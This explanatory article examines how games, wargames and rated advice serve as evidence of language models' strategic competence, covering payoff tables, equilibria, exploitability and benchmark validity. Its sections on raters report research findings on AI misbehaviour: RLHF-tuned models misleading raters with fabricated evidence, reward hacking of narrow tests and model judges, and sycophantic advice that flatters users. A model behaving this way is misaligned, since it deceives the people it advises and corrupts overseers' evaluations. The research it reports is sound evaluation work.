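# Games and wargames as evidence of language models' strategic competence

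## What a test of strategic competence has to show

Strategic competence is skill at choosing actions whose results depend on what other agents choose. Negotiators, bidders, generals and heads of government all need it. Researchers now also test for it in large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because people ask them for advice on such choices and have begun to let them act on their own. In some tests, the model plays a game, and the game's rules determine its score. These games range from small payoff tables to wargames, in which players take the parts of opposing powers in a conflict. In other tests, the model gives advice, and people or other models rate it.

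A score from any of these tests describes one model in one setting. People who cite the score usually want to know whether the model would make better strategic decisions elsewhere, and most of the difficulty lies in inferring this from the score.

### One negotiation as a game

A choice can be hard without being strategic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Game Theory* explains the difference with two examples. Someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill need only consider the rock's mass, the slope and the likely damage to the foot. Someone who wants to kick a person down the hill must consider that the person may see the kick coming, dodge it or hit back. Only the second choice is strategic; the first is "parametric", because the rock takes no action to help or thwart the kicker.

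Selling a used van involves both parametric and strategic problems. The seller must estimate what repairs the van needs, which is a parametric problem because the van has no goals and cannot try to mislead her. She must also decide what price to ask. The result depends on what the buyer will pay, which he has good reason to hide, and his offer depends on how low he thinks she will go.

To model the sale as a game, suppose the van is worth €6,000 to the seller and €10,000 to the buyer. A sale then adds €4,000 of value, called the surplus, and the price determines how they share it. For simplicity, each writes down a price of either €7,000 or €9,000 without seeing the other's. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade halfway between the two prices. Otherwise there is no sale.

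| | Buyer offers €7,000 | Buyer offers €9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller asks €7,000** | 1,000 / 3,000 | 2,000 / 2,000 |
| **Seller asks €9,000** | 0 / 0 | 3,000 / 1,000 |

Each cell gives the seller's payoff and then the buyer's. A payoff is the number that a game's rules assign to a player for an outcome, which here is the player's share of the surplus in euros. In game theory, payoffs represent whatever the player prefers, but in a test of a language model, the designer sets them. This table doesn't account for a real seller who may want the van gone by Friday or live next door to the buyer.

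A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent strategy. If the seller is sure that the buyer will offer €7,000, her best response is to ask €7,000, because she then gains €1,000 instead of nothing. If she is sure that he will offer €9,000, she should ask €9,000. If she is unsure, her best response depends on q, the probability that he offers €9,000. Asking €9,000 brings her 3,000q on average, and asking €7,000 brings her 1,000 + 1,000q, so the high ask is better whenever q is above one half. The strategic part is estimating q correctly, since the arithmetic is easy once she has it.

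An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The van game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where both players write €7,000 and one where both write €9,000. (In a third, each player tosses a fair coin to choose between the two prices. Each then expects €1,500, and one time in four there is no sale.) The seller prefers the €9,000 equilibrium and the buyer prefers the €7,000 one, and the definition doesn't determine which to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most games in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss have more than one equilibrium.

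An equilibrium is also not necessarily a good result for the players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two suspects does better by confessing, no matter what the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess. In the encyclopedia's version, they then get five years in prison each, but would have got two each if both had stayed silent.

A player's average result therefore depends as much on the opponent pool, the set of players it faced, as on the player itself. For example, a seller who always asks €9,000 earns €3,000 a van from buyers who offer €9,000 and nothing from buyers who offer €7,000. For some games, analysts can avoid this problem by computing a strategy's exploitability, which is how much it loses, relative to equilibrium play, against the opponent best suited to beat it.

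Actual haggling is more complicated than the table. It goes on for several rounds, so a strategy has to include a reply to every possible counteroffer. Neither side knows the other's limit. The two sides also talk, largely by making promises that nobody can enforce, which game theorists call cheap talk. Adding any of these features brings the game closer to real bargaining but makes it harder for an analyst to work out what the right move would have been.

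### What plays the game

A language model starts out as a base model. Developers gather a body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to each token given the ones before it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where uᵢ is a token, k is the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ stands for the parameters. This quantity does not take into account whether a negotiator in the text got a good price. The training text includes both good and bad negotiators, and the model learns how conversations involving either tend to continue. Given the opening line of the van negotiation, a base model may well write both parts until they reach a deal. Doing that convincingly probably takes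 some representation of how bargaining works, which is one reason to test base models as strategists.

Most people never use a base model directly. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers, and then tune it towards the answers that raters prefer. The older standard method for this preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the raters' verdicts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and adjusts the language model using the preference data. Some developers use a stronger model in place of the raters. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the aim is a model that follows instructions, fabricates less and avoids offensive answers,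 but the tuning usually weakens some other abilities, a loss known as the alignment tax. A rater who compares two messages to the van's buyer can see which is clearer or more courteous, but normally can't see what the van sold for. So preference tuning could make a model better or worse at bargaining, or merely more pleasant to bargain with, and only comparing models with and without it can show which. Such comparisons need care, because many released models have also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether code compiles or a sum is correct, replaces the raters.

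Neither kind of model can play a game by itself, because it only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, presents the game to the model and turns its replies into moves. For a payoff table, the harness has to put every cell into words. *CHBench* (2025), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, uses a prompt template with one sentence per cell, stating what the model and its opponent will each receive if they choose a given pair of numbered actions. In the van game, the prompt would state that the model is the seller, that the van is worth €6,000 to it and that it must name one price. If the reply gives €7,000 as acceptable and €9,000 as preferred, the harness needs a rule for which figure counts. The wording of the prompt matters too, because models can answer differently when it is only rephrased or reordered. A game score therefore measures the model and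 the harness together.

Most of this work uses four kinds of environment. In a matrix game, each player picks an action without seeing the others' picks, and a table like the one above gives the payoffs. In a bargaining game, players exchange offers, and often messages, over whether to trade and how to divide the surplus. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, as the European powers before the First World War, write their moves in secret and reveal them together. Players negotiate privately before each round of moves in the "press" version and exchange no messages in the "no-press" version. In a crisis simulation, players act as states or leaders and choose actions over several turns, often with no agreed payoffs for the outcomes.

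### Three claims, and what each one needs

Suppose that a model does well at selling vans in such a test. People may use its score to support any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model did well in this game.
2. The model is a better strategist across games.
3. The model makes, or advises, better real decisions.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule that governs the list: the further a claim goes beyond what a test measured, the more evidence it needs. In the paper's example, a system that solves olympiad mathematics problems can probably also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, but its success is weak evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning in general. The paper also distinguishes claims about a criterion, which one can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which is abstract and can only be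 approached through indicators. The average price obtained in the van game is a criterion, and strategic competence is a construct. Stanford HAI's brief for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), reduces the procedure to asking what is being claimed, what the test covered and whether the two match.

Even the claim about this one game extends beyond the plays observed to further plays of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out sufficient conditions for that inference in the case of predictive benchmarks. The test cases must be independent of the model, which rules out cases from its training data. They must also be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. The number needed can be larger than one might expect. Suppose one seller always asks €9,000, another always asks €7,000, and buyers offer €9,000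 half the time. Both sellers have an expected payoff of €1,500, but after 25 negotiations each, chance alone will put their averages more than €300 apart about a third of the time. Independent draws are also harder to ensure in games, because an opponent, unlike an image in a test set, may react to the model. If the opponent learns from one round to the next, the rounds are not separate observations, and it is safer to count whole matches.

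"Better strategist across games" is a claim about a construct, and more plays of the van game will not establish it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman: any set of observations fits several generalisations equally well, and these differ only on cases that nobody has yet examined. Imagine a model that earned €3,000 from each of a hundred buyers, all of whom offered €9,000. The model may estimate what the buyer will do and respond to that, or it may always ask for the higher number. The hundred results fit both descriptions, and so would a thousand more from the same buyers. Testing the model on a buyer who offers €7,000, and whose past offers it can see, would start to show which description is right.

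The claim therefore needs variation chosen to separate strategic skill from other explanations of the scores. Together, the games should cover the important aspects of the construct, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls content validity; a set made up only of price negotiations would leave out alliances, for instance. Scores should agree with other measures of strategic skill (convergent validity) and not simply reflect something else, such as arithmetic or obedience to a reply format (discriminant validity). *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers also need a nomological network, a theory that specifies in advance how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable measures, so that the correlations can support or contradict it. Salaudeen and colleagues agree that such networks matter and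 say that the field still lacks an explicit one for AI. Until it has one, the most direct evidence is transfer, meaning that a result also holds outside the setting that produced it. For a claim that one model is the better strategist, the ranking has to transfer. If model A beats model B at selling vans but loses to it in half of the other games, it is wrong to call A the better strategist.

Applying test results to real decisions raises a different kind of difficulty, because the thing under study changes along the way. Reynolds expresses the problem as Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁), which means that good grounds for each of two inferences do not guarantee good grounds for the inference that runs from the start of one to the end of the other. The combined inference requires the two to match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or separate evidence that connects them.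 When a company uses a model to help it buy vans, all five can differ from the test. The object tested was a model in a harness, whereas the company relies on an employee who reads the model's suggestion and may ignore it. The population changes from simulated buyers to dealers. The test conditions were a single sealed price with known values, while the real purchase takes a week of phone calls about a van of uncertain condition. The test outcome was points, but the company also cares whether the dealer will sell to it again. The period differs too, since the developer may have replaced the tested model by the time anyone uses it.

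Researchers disagree to some extent about whether a score must be shown to measure strategic competence before it can be used to predict real decisions. Salaudeen and colleagues, following earlier work in educational testing, accept that a score that reliably predicts the outcome that matters can be used for that purpose even while the construct behind it is in dispute. This seems right, and it is also practical. A company that needs to buy vans could let some randomly chosen staff use the model's advice, then compare the prices they pay, and later the company's relations with their dealers, with those of their colleagues. But Reynolds points out that a local study like this may bypass the benchmark instead of extending it. The company would learn how the advice affects real decisions without looking at a game. The game score would be evidence about those decisions only if someone showed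 that models with higher scores also help staff get better deals.

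## Choosing between payoffs and ratings of advice

A company whose staff use a model's advice to buy vans could judge the advice by the prices they pay. It could also ask the staff to rate the advice, which is cheaper and gives an answer the same day. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Four kinds of test

Any such test involves two separate choices. The tester decides whether the model makes moves in a game or advises a person who makes them, and also how to score the result. An outcome-scored test uses the payoff or result that the environment's rules produce, with no judge of quality. In a rater-judged test, people or models read an answer and rate its quality. Moves and advice can each be scored either way.

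| | The rules give the score | A rater gives the score |
|---|---|---|
| **The model makes the moves** | The model names a price for the van, and its score is its share of the surplus. | A sales manager reads the transcript and grades the model's bargaining. |
| **The model gives advice** | A person bargains with the advice at hand, and the score is that person's share. | The person, or an expert, reads the advice and grades it. |

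Cicero, a system from Meta, plays Diplomacy and writes its own messages to the other players. The game's rules determine the winner, so no judge needs to score its moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 games with two to four humans in each, and Cicero won 20 of them. However, copies of Cicero filled every seat that the humans left, about 59% of the total, so equal skill would have given it around 14 wins.

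Raters can also score moves. In a later set of Diplomacy games, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, 2024) asked players how friendly each opponent seemed and whether they believed its messages. These answers show how others perceive a player, which matters in a game of alliances, but a player who seems friendly can still lose.

A rating of a model's advice describes only the text, whereas a payoff reflects what a person did after reading it and so depends on the person as well as the model.

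### How a rater-judged test works

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) ran a test of this kind on business strategy. They started with 309 business plans that founders had sent to a European startup accelerator, a programme that gives new firms money and mentoring. After removing plans that were incomplete, unusually long or short, or written in the local language, they randomly picked five that the accelerator had accepted and five it had rejected. They gave GPT-3.5, now several generations old, each founder's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan: the solution, the market and how to reach customers.

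The raters were 250 people in the United States with experience of investing in young companies. Each read all ten plans and was randomly shown the founder's version or the model's. Nothing on the page showed who had written it. They scored each plan from 1 to 10 on five criteria, said whether the accelerator should accept it, and estimated how likely they would be to invest.

The model's versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher overall, and raters recommended accepting about 62% of them, compared with 57% of the founders' versions. The whole advantage came from the weaker ventures, those the accelerator had rejected, where the model's versions scored 0.29 standard deviations higher. For ventures the accelerator had accepted, the model's versions scored no higher than the founders'.

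Raters responded mostly to writing quality and the execution plan, where the model led by 0.23 standard deviations on each. Its lead was only 0.09 on investment potential, 0.07 on viability and 0.02 on innovation. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim had partly anticipated the effect of writing quality and used a model to correct the founders' spelling and grammar first, but the texts could still differ in how well they were written. To keep the two versions similar in length, they also generated several candidates for each plan and kept the closest match. The prompt for making a plan longer asked for details that investors would like to know, including the execution plan, investment potential and viability, which the raters were also scoring.

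There is some evidence that the ratings were informative. Without knowing the accelerator's decisions, raters scored the founders' plans it had accepted about 0.55 standard deviations higher than those it had rejected. But those decisions were also judgements about applications, and the study didn't measure how any venture later performed. No company carried out the model's plans, so they had no results to measure. The ratings support the claim that GPT-3.5 could write plans that investors liked about as much as founders' plans. Even that claim rests on only ten ventures, although the study collected 2,500 ratings.

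### What raters can't see

A rater who sees only the advice has to guess what would happen if someone followed it. But showing the rater what did happen can make the rater's judgment worse.

Suppose a seller can follow one of two pieces of advice. Advice A is to hold out for a deal worth 70 to her, which closes with probability 0.4. Advice B is to aim for a deal worth 45 to her, which closes with probability 0.8. If there is no deal, she gets nothing. The expected payoff is 0.4 × 70 = 28 for A and 0.8 × 45 = 36 for B, so B is better by an average of 8 per negotiation.

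Now suppose that a rater reads one transcript for each piece of advice, and both end in a deal. She sees 70 for A and 45 for B, so she prefers A. She can't tell from the transcripts that A fails three times in five. This can easily happen, for instance when a vendor's case studies include only deals that closed, or when the tester threw out negotiations that ended without agreement.

Choosing the transcripts at random helps only somewhat, because the rater would still choose the worse advice almost as often as the better one. With one random run of each, A looks better whenever it closes, which is 40% of the time. B looks better when it closes and A doesn't, which is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time. In the other 12%, both fail.

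In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that seeing outcomes can also correct a rater's judgement of shopping advice. They tuned two copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to advise customers. One learned from preferences given straight after the conversation, and the other from preferences given after a simulated purchase had shown whether the product met the customer's needs. A larger model stood in for the customer in both cases. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the copies. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. The payoff was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

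| | Tuned on immediate judgements | Tuned on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of users who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Customers of one adviser would have done better on average by buying nothing, yet the immediate ratings showed no difference between the two advisers.

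Liang and colleagues explain the gap with a formula for the rater's immediate judgement, V = E[EU(s, z)], where EU is the utility the user can expect and z is the rater's state of mind after the conversation. The average is over states of the world s, drawn from the rater's belief b(s | z). Advice can raise V, and get the same rating, either by improving the user's prospects or by making b too optimistic.

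Learning the outcome helped these shoppers because the outcome depended almost entirely on whether the advice was true. One purchase is enough to expose a false claim that a television has 8K resolution. In the seller's case, the outcome of any one negotiation depends largely on luck. A tester should therefore show raters single outcomes only when luck plays a small part, and otherwise show them how often the advice works.

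### Persuasive and agreeable advice

Raters can also go wrong when they have all the information they need. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions with answer keys, so they could count the raters' mistakes. In one experiment, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The raters, 35 people experienced in careful reading, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues compared the model before and after tuning it with a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences between chatbot answers. Tuning raised the raters' approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. On questions the model got wrong both before and after tuning, raters accepted 46.7% of its wrong answers before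 tuning and 70.2% after. The tuned model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

This result no longer looks like good evidence about preference tuning in general, though people have often cited it as such. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories to a small fraction of their length. Using GPT-4o as a checker, they found that in 86–88% of the examples the shortened story didn't contain enough to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories. Under these conditions, the model being tuned had little way to learn to answer correctly, though it could learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They re-ran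 only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human part of the study. They still think it plausible that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead, and object only to the size and source of the effect reported here.

The finding about raters holds despite this criticism, because people with the story in front of them accepted most of the well-argued wrong answers, however those answers came about. Someone rating strategic advice usually has a harder task, because they have no passage in which to look up what the other side will do.

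Agreeing with the rater can also raise a score. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute in which an online community had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. They then read a response that either took that person's side or agreed with the community. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to be sycophantic (too ready to flatter or agree with the user) or not to be.

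In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic advice about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. But the sycophantic advice also left them surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the live chats, this willingness was 10% lower. Cheng and colleagues published the final version in *Science* in March 2026. It reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and finds that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

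These experiments didn't follow the conflicts to their end, so they can't show that the sycophantic advice led to worse results. In an exploratory analysis, however, the sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. People rated these responses higher, even though strategic advice depends on a good estimate of what the other party will do.

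The person who asked for advice is therefore a poor rater of it if they already favour one course of action. A tester can instead use raters who don't know what the asker was hoping to hear. The tester can also give the model the same negotiation twice, told once by the buyer and once by the seller. If the model tells both that they hold the stronger position, at least one of them is getting bad advice.

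### Models as raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, so testers often use another model instead. They usually justify this by arguing that the model's scores agree with people's. In a second study, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim had GPT-3.5 score 138 startup competition plans that experienced investors had already judged. The model's scores correlated at 0.52 with the investors' average scores.

Individual investors agreed with each other much less, with an intraclass correlation of 0.25. This doesn't show that the model was a better judge than an investor, because each plan's average came from about four investors, and averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores. By the standard formula, the averages of two separate four-person panels should correlate at about (4 × 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.57. The model agreed with the panel nearly as well as a second panel would have, which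 is impressive for such an old model. Agreement was much weaker on innovation (0.21) than on financials (0.57).

Agreement with investors is useful only if the investors are right. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) acknowledge that such agreement could reflect biases that people and models share, and they tested judgements against a real outcome. They took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and had launched after the models' training data ended. Each model read short anonymous summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. It compared all 435 pairs in both orders, because the order of presentation can affect a model's choice. The researchers used each model's predictions to rank the projects, then compared the ranking with the money eventually raised.

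The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved a rank correlation of 0.74 and put 79% of the pairs in the right order. Three investors with MBA training scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The combined judgement of 346 managers scored 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The evidence that the best model beat the best investor is weaker than these numbers suggest, because there were only 30 projects and the p-value for the difference was 0.063. Even so, the managers' result is a reason for caution about using experienced people's ratings as the standard for a model judge.

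The study supports using models to predict which pitches will attract money, but gives less support to using them to grade other models' advice. None of the founders had tuned their project to get a high rating from the model that would judge it, whereas developers do tune models against model judges. When Liang and colleagues tuned a model this way using immediate judgements, the simulated customer's satisfaction kept rising during training while the payoff fell below zero. In Chandna and colleagues' reproduction of the original story experiment, the tuned model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and its reward still went up.

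Model judges are safer for narrow questions that people can check, such as whether advice says what happens if the buyer refuses, than for broad ones, such as whether the advice is good strategy. Cheng and colleagues used a model judge to decide whether a response explicitly endorsed the user's action, after comparing its decisions with human ones.

### Scoring advice by what it earns

Gu and colleagues scored advice by its results in games of Diplomacy. They turned Cicero into an adviser that used a human player's position and messages to suggest what to do next. Their 12 games involved 41 players, some experienced and others new to the game. On every turn, each player randomly received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. The score was the number of supply centres (the spaces on the map that count as points) that the player gained or lost that turn. A regression separated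 the effect of the advice from the effects of the player's experience, the player's country and the stage of the game.

Players did best on turns when they received both suggested moves and suggested messages. Suggested moves alone helped slightly, while having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 supply centres a turn. Suggested messages alone were associated with worse results. The effects are small, and the design probably makes them harder to detect, because a good move may not win a supply centre until a turn or two later, when the player may be receiving different advice.

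The results also depend on how people used the advice. Newcomers accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves, but experienced players accepted only 6.4%. Both groups accepted an even smaller share of the suggested messages. Gu and colleagues argue that reading advice can help a player who doesn't follow it, and many of the messages players sent were close to the suggested ones. Still, the payoff measures how much the advice helped these players, which is often what a buyer of such a system needs to know, but not how good the advice would have been for someone who followed all of it.

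Players also rated the advice in a survey after each game, so their ratings can be compared with the payoffs. Many found the suggested moves helpful, which fits the payoffs. They described the suggested messages as useful for quick, simple communication, and some regretted not using them more. Yet players who received only messages did worse, which the ratings alone would not have shown. Perhaps the messages were bad, or reading them used up time in a ten-minute turn.

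The same games show why a strong player may be a weaker adviser. Cicero's suggestions tended to suit its own plans. When a player wanted an alliance, Cicero sometimes proposed moves that the ally would have seen as hostile. Cicero might have been able to follow up such a move, but the player had a different plan. A high score for a model's own moves therefore doesn't establish that its advice will help, or vice versa.

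### What payoffs leave out

Payoffs avoid the problem of persuasive writing, but they are noisy. In the earlier example, advice B yields 8 more per negotiation than advice A on average, but the difference between a single negotiation with each has a standard deviation of about 39. After 25 negotiations with each, A would still be ahead about 15% of the time. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error after about 94 negotiations with each.

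Testing both pieces of advice on the same buyers reduces the number of buyers needed. If every buyer who would accept the large deal would also accept the smaller one, A earns 25 more than B with 40% of buyers, B earns 45 more than A with another 40%, and neither closes a deal with the rest. The average gap is still 8, but about 63 buyers are now enough. Testing that many is easy with simulated buyers and much harder with people. For example, the 12 Diplomacy games took 117 hours of play.

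More runs won't help if the payoff measures the wrong thing. Suppose the seller owes a debt and will lose her business unless this deal brings in at least 60. Advice A saves her business 40% of the time, and advice B never does. A is the better advice for her, but a test that averages the proceeds will increasingly favour B as runs are added. The rater who preferred A after seeing one lucky transcript would have been right about this seller, though for a bad reason.

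A narrow payoff can also reward the wrong skill. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, tuning used no rater. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. Tuning raised the share of programs that human checkers approved by 14.3 percentage points, but hardly raised the share that passed the full set of tests. (The training cut off some of the problem descriptions here too, so the size of the effect is uncertain.) A negotiation test that counts only the price can similarly reward a model that lies about the van's condition, unless the rules penalize being caught.

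### When nobody can write down the payoff

Choosing a better payoff is sometimes impossible. When a government decides how to respond to a blockade, for example, its ministers may disagree about how to weigh lives against territory or a quick settlement against a lasting one. The situation will occur only once. Its consequences will take years to appear, and by then many other causes will have contributed to them. Some scholars of business strategy, whose views Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde summarise, think many company decisions are similar because the goals are unclear, nobody knows the probabilities, and the strategy changes the environment in which it has to succeed.

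A tester can still assign points to the outcomes of a simulated blockade, but those points reflect the tester's own judgement of what matters, made before reading the advice. Calling the result outcome-scored hides that judgement in the rules, where few readers will look for it. Several raters who read the advice and give reasons for their scores can notice a consideration that the tester forgot. Any disagreement between them is also visible, which helps readers decide how far to trust the average.

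This is a good case for using ratings, and it makes the quality of the raters more important. Raters should see everything the adviser saw and have enough time to check it. They should score the advice before learning of any outcome that depended heavily on luck. The tester can remove the advisers' names and, as far as possible, differences in length and polish. Specific questions are better than a general grade, so the tester can ask which replies the other side could make, which of those replies the advice covers, and which of the advice's factual claims are false.

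The tester can also measure the raters' errors by including cases with known answers, as Wen and colleagues did with their answer keys. One such case would be the choice between advice A and advice B for a seller who only wants the highest average return. Raters would see a few transcripts of each and how often each led to a deal. If many still chose A, their scores for advice on the blockade would deserve little weight.

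## Testing play in matrix games and other games with known solutions

A game is solved when an analyst can calculate its equilibrium and the best response to any strategy an opponent might use. A tester can then score each move by how far it falls short of the best one. This scoring needs no rater and depends much less on luck, and testers can also use the known answers to find a rater's errors. However, games small enough to solve are far simpler than most real negotiations or conflicts.

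### Scoring a move against the best one

In the following game, two players each choose Heads or Tails without seeing the other's choice. The table shows what the row player receives. The game is zero-sum, so the column player loses whatever the row player gains.

| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Heads** | +2 | −1 |
| **Row plays Tails** | −1 | +1 |

If the column player chooses Heads with probability q, Heads earns the row player 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on average, and Tails earns 1 − 2q. Regret is the gap between the best action's expected payoff and that of the action chosen:

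regret(a, q) = maxₐ′ u(a′, q) − u(a, q)

Here u is the expected payoff, a is the chosen action and a′ ranges over all available actions. When q is 0.6, Heads earns 0.8 and Tails earns −0.2, so a model that plays Tails has a regret of 1. Its regret is still 1 if the opponent happens to play Tails and the model wins the round.

To calculate regret, the tester has to know the opponent's strategy. Exploitability requires only the model's own strategy. A row player who chooses Heads with probability p earns 3p − 1 against Heads and 1 − 2p against Tails, and an opponent who knows p will choose whichever leaves the row player with less. The row player's best protection is to make the two equal, which gives p = 0.4 and a payoff of 0.2 either way. This is the equilibrium strategy, and 0.2 is the value of the game, v. The exploitability of any other strategy is the amount by which its worst case falls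 below that value:

exploitability(p) = v − min_q u(p, q)

Always playing Heads has a worst case of −1, so its exploitability is 0.2 − (−1) = 1.2.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to newly generated zero-sum games, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The model reads a payoff matrix A and states mixed strategies (a probability for each action) p for the row player and q for the column player. Its score depends on the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response, maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ, which is zero only at an equilibrium.

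If a model only names moves, the tester has to estimate p from how often it chooses each one, and the estimate will be slightly off. In the Heads-or-Tails game, a player that follows the equilibrium exactly would appear to have an exploitability of about 0.1, on average, after 100 independent plays. A harness that always takes the model's most probable answer makes the error much larger, because the model then plays the same move every time. Asking the model for its probabilities avoids this problem, but a model that can calculate the right probabilities may still play badly. Both methods also assume that the harness parses replies correctly and that the tester has the right equilibrium.

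Solved games can include hidden information. In Kuhn poker, which uses only a Jack, a Queen and a King, in one equilibrium the first player bluffs with the Jack a third of the time. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) reports the exploitability of two models in five games, before and after training for strategic play. Exploitability fell to zero for both models in Kuhn poker, but across all ten combinations of model and game it fell in five, rose in four and stayed the same in one. GTBench (2024) was an early attempt to gather games into one benchmark for language models, and the newer GENSTRAT includes 27 solved games.

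### How the opponent pool changes the ranking

An equilibrium strategy limits losses, but it doesn't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. The table compares it with always playing Heads in the game above, against two predictable opponents.

| Row player's average payoff | Opponent always plays Heads | Opponent always plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Always plays Heads** | 2 | −1 |
| **Plays Heads with probability 0.4** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
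| **Best response to this opponent** | 2 | 1 |

A player who always chooses Heads averages 1.4 against a pool in which 80% of opponents always play Heads and the rest always play Tails, while the equilibrium player averages 0.2. If only 20% of the pool always plays Heads, the same player averages −0.4 and comes last. The ranking reverses when the share of Heads players passes 40%, although neither player's strategy has changed.

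The equilibrium player's regret is 1.8 a round against an opponent who always plays Heads. A more skilful player would notice the pattern and switch to Heads, then switch back if the opponent changed. But an opponent who anticipates any move away from equilibrium can exploit it, so exploitability alone can't measure skill at adapting.

Poker results show the same dependence on opponents. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) tested language models up to GPT-4o and o4-mini against four conventional poker programs, with 100 games for each method. Some of the larger models held their own against, or beat, programs that don't play equilibrium strategies. The models did poorly against CFR+, which aims for equilibrium play. A benchmark with only the first kind of opponent would make the larger models look like strong poker players. (A hundred games is also a small sample in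 poker, where the cards cause large swings.)

An average over the pool can also hide the fact that most of the winnings came from a single weak opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which describes a poker agent trained to exploit weak play, avoids this by reporting the result against each opponent separately. It also divides each result by what a best response would have earned, and tests the agent against an equilibrium player. Tests of language models would be much easier to interpret if they did the same.

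### Repeated games with no single right strategy

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting (confessing, in the story of the two suspects) gives a player a better result than cooperating, whatever the other player does. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player can punish a defection in a later round, so cooperating may become worthwhile.

The players' best strategy depends on whether they know when the game will end. If they know it lasts ten rounds, both should defect in the last one, because neither has any future cooperation to protect. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens, cooperating in round nine brings no reward either. The same argument applies all the way back to round one, so in equilibrium both players defect in every round.

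This argument fails if there is always a chance of another round. Let d be that chance, and suppose each player gets 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A well-known strategy, Grim Trigger, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Against it, always cooperating earns 3/(1 − d) on average. Always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when d is 0.5 or more.

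But cooperating with an opponent who always defects is a mistake from the first round. A player must make its first move before it knows which opponent it faces, so no strategy is best against both.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used these payoffs in seven tournaments that mixed language models with hand-written strategies. Most began with 24 players, including two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as Grim Trigger and Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The language models were small, inexpensive ones from OpenAI and Google, with one from Anthropic in the final tournament. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round. The prompt gave this probability and instructed the models to maximise their total score.

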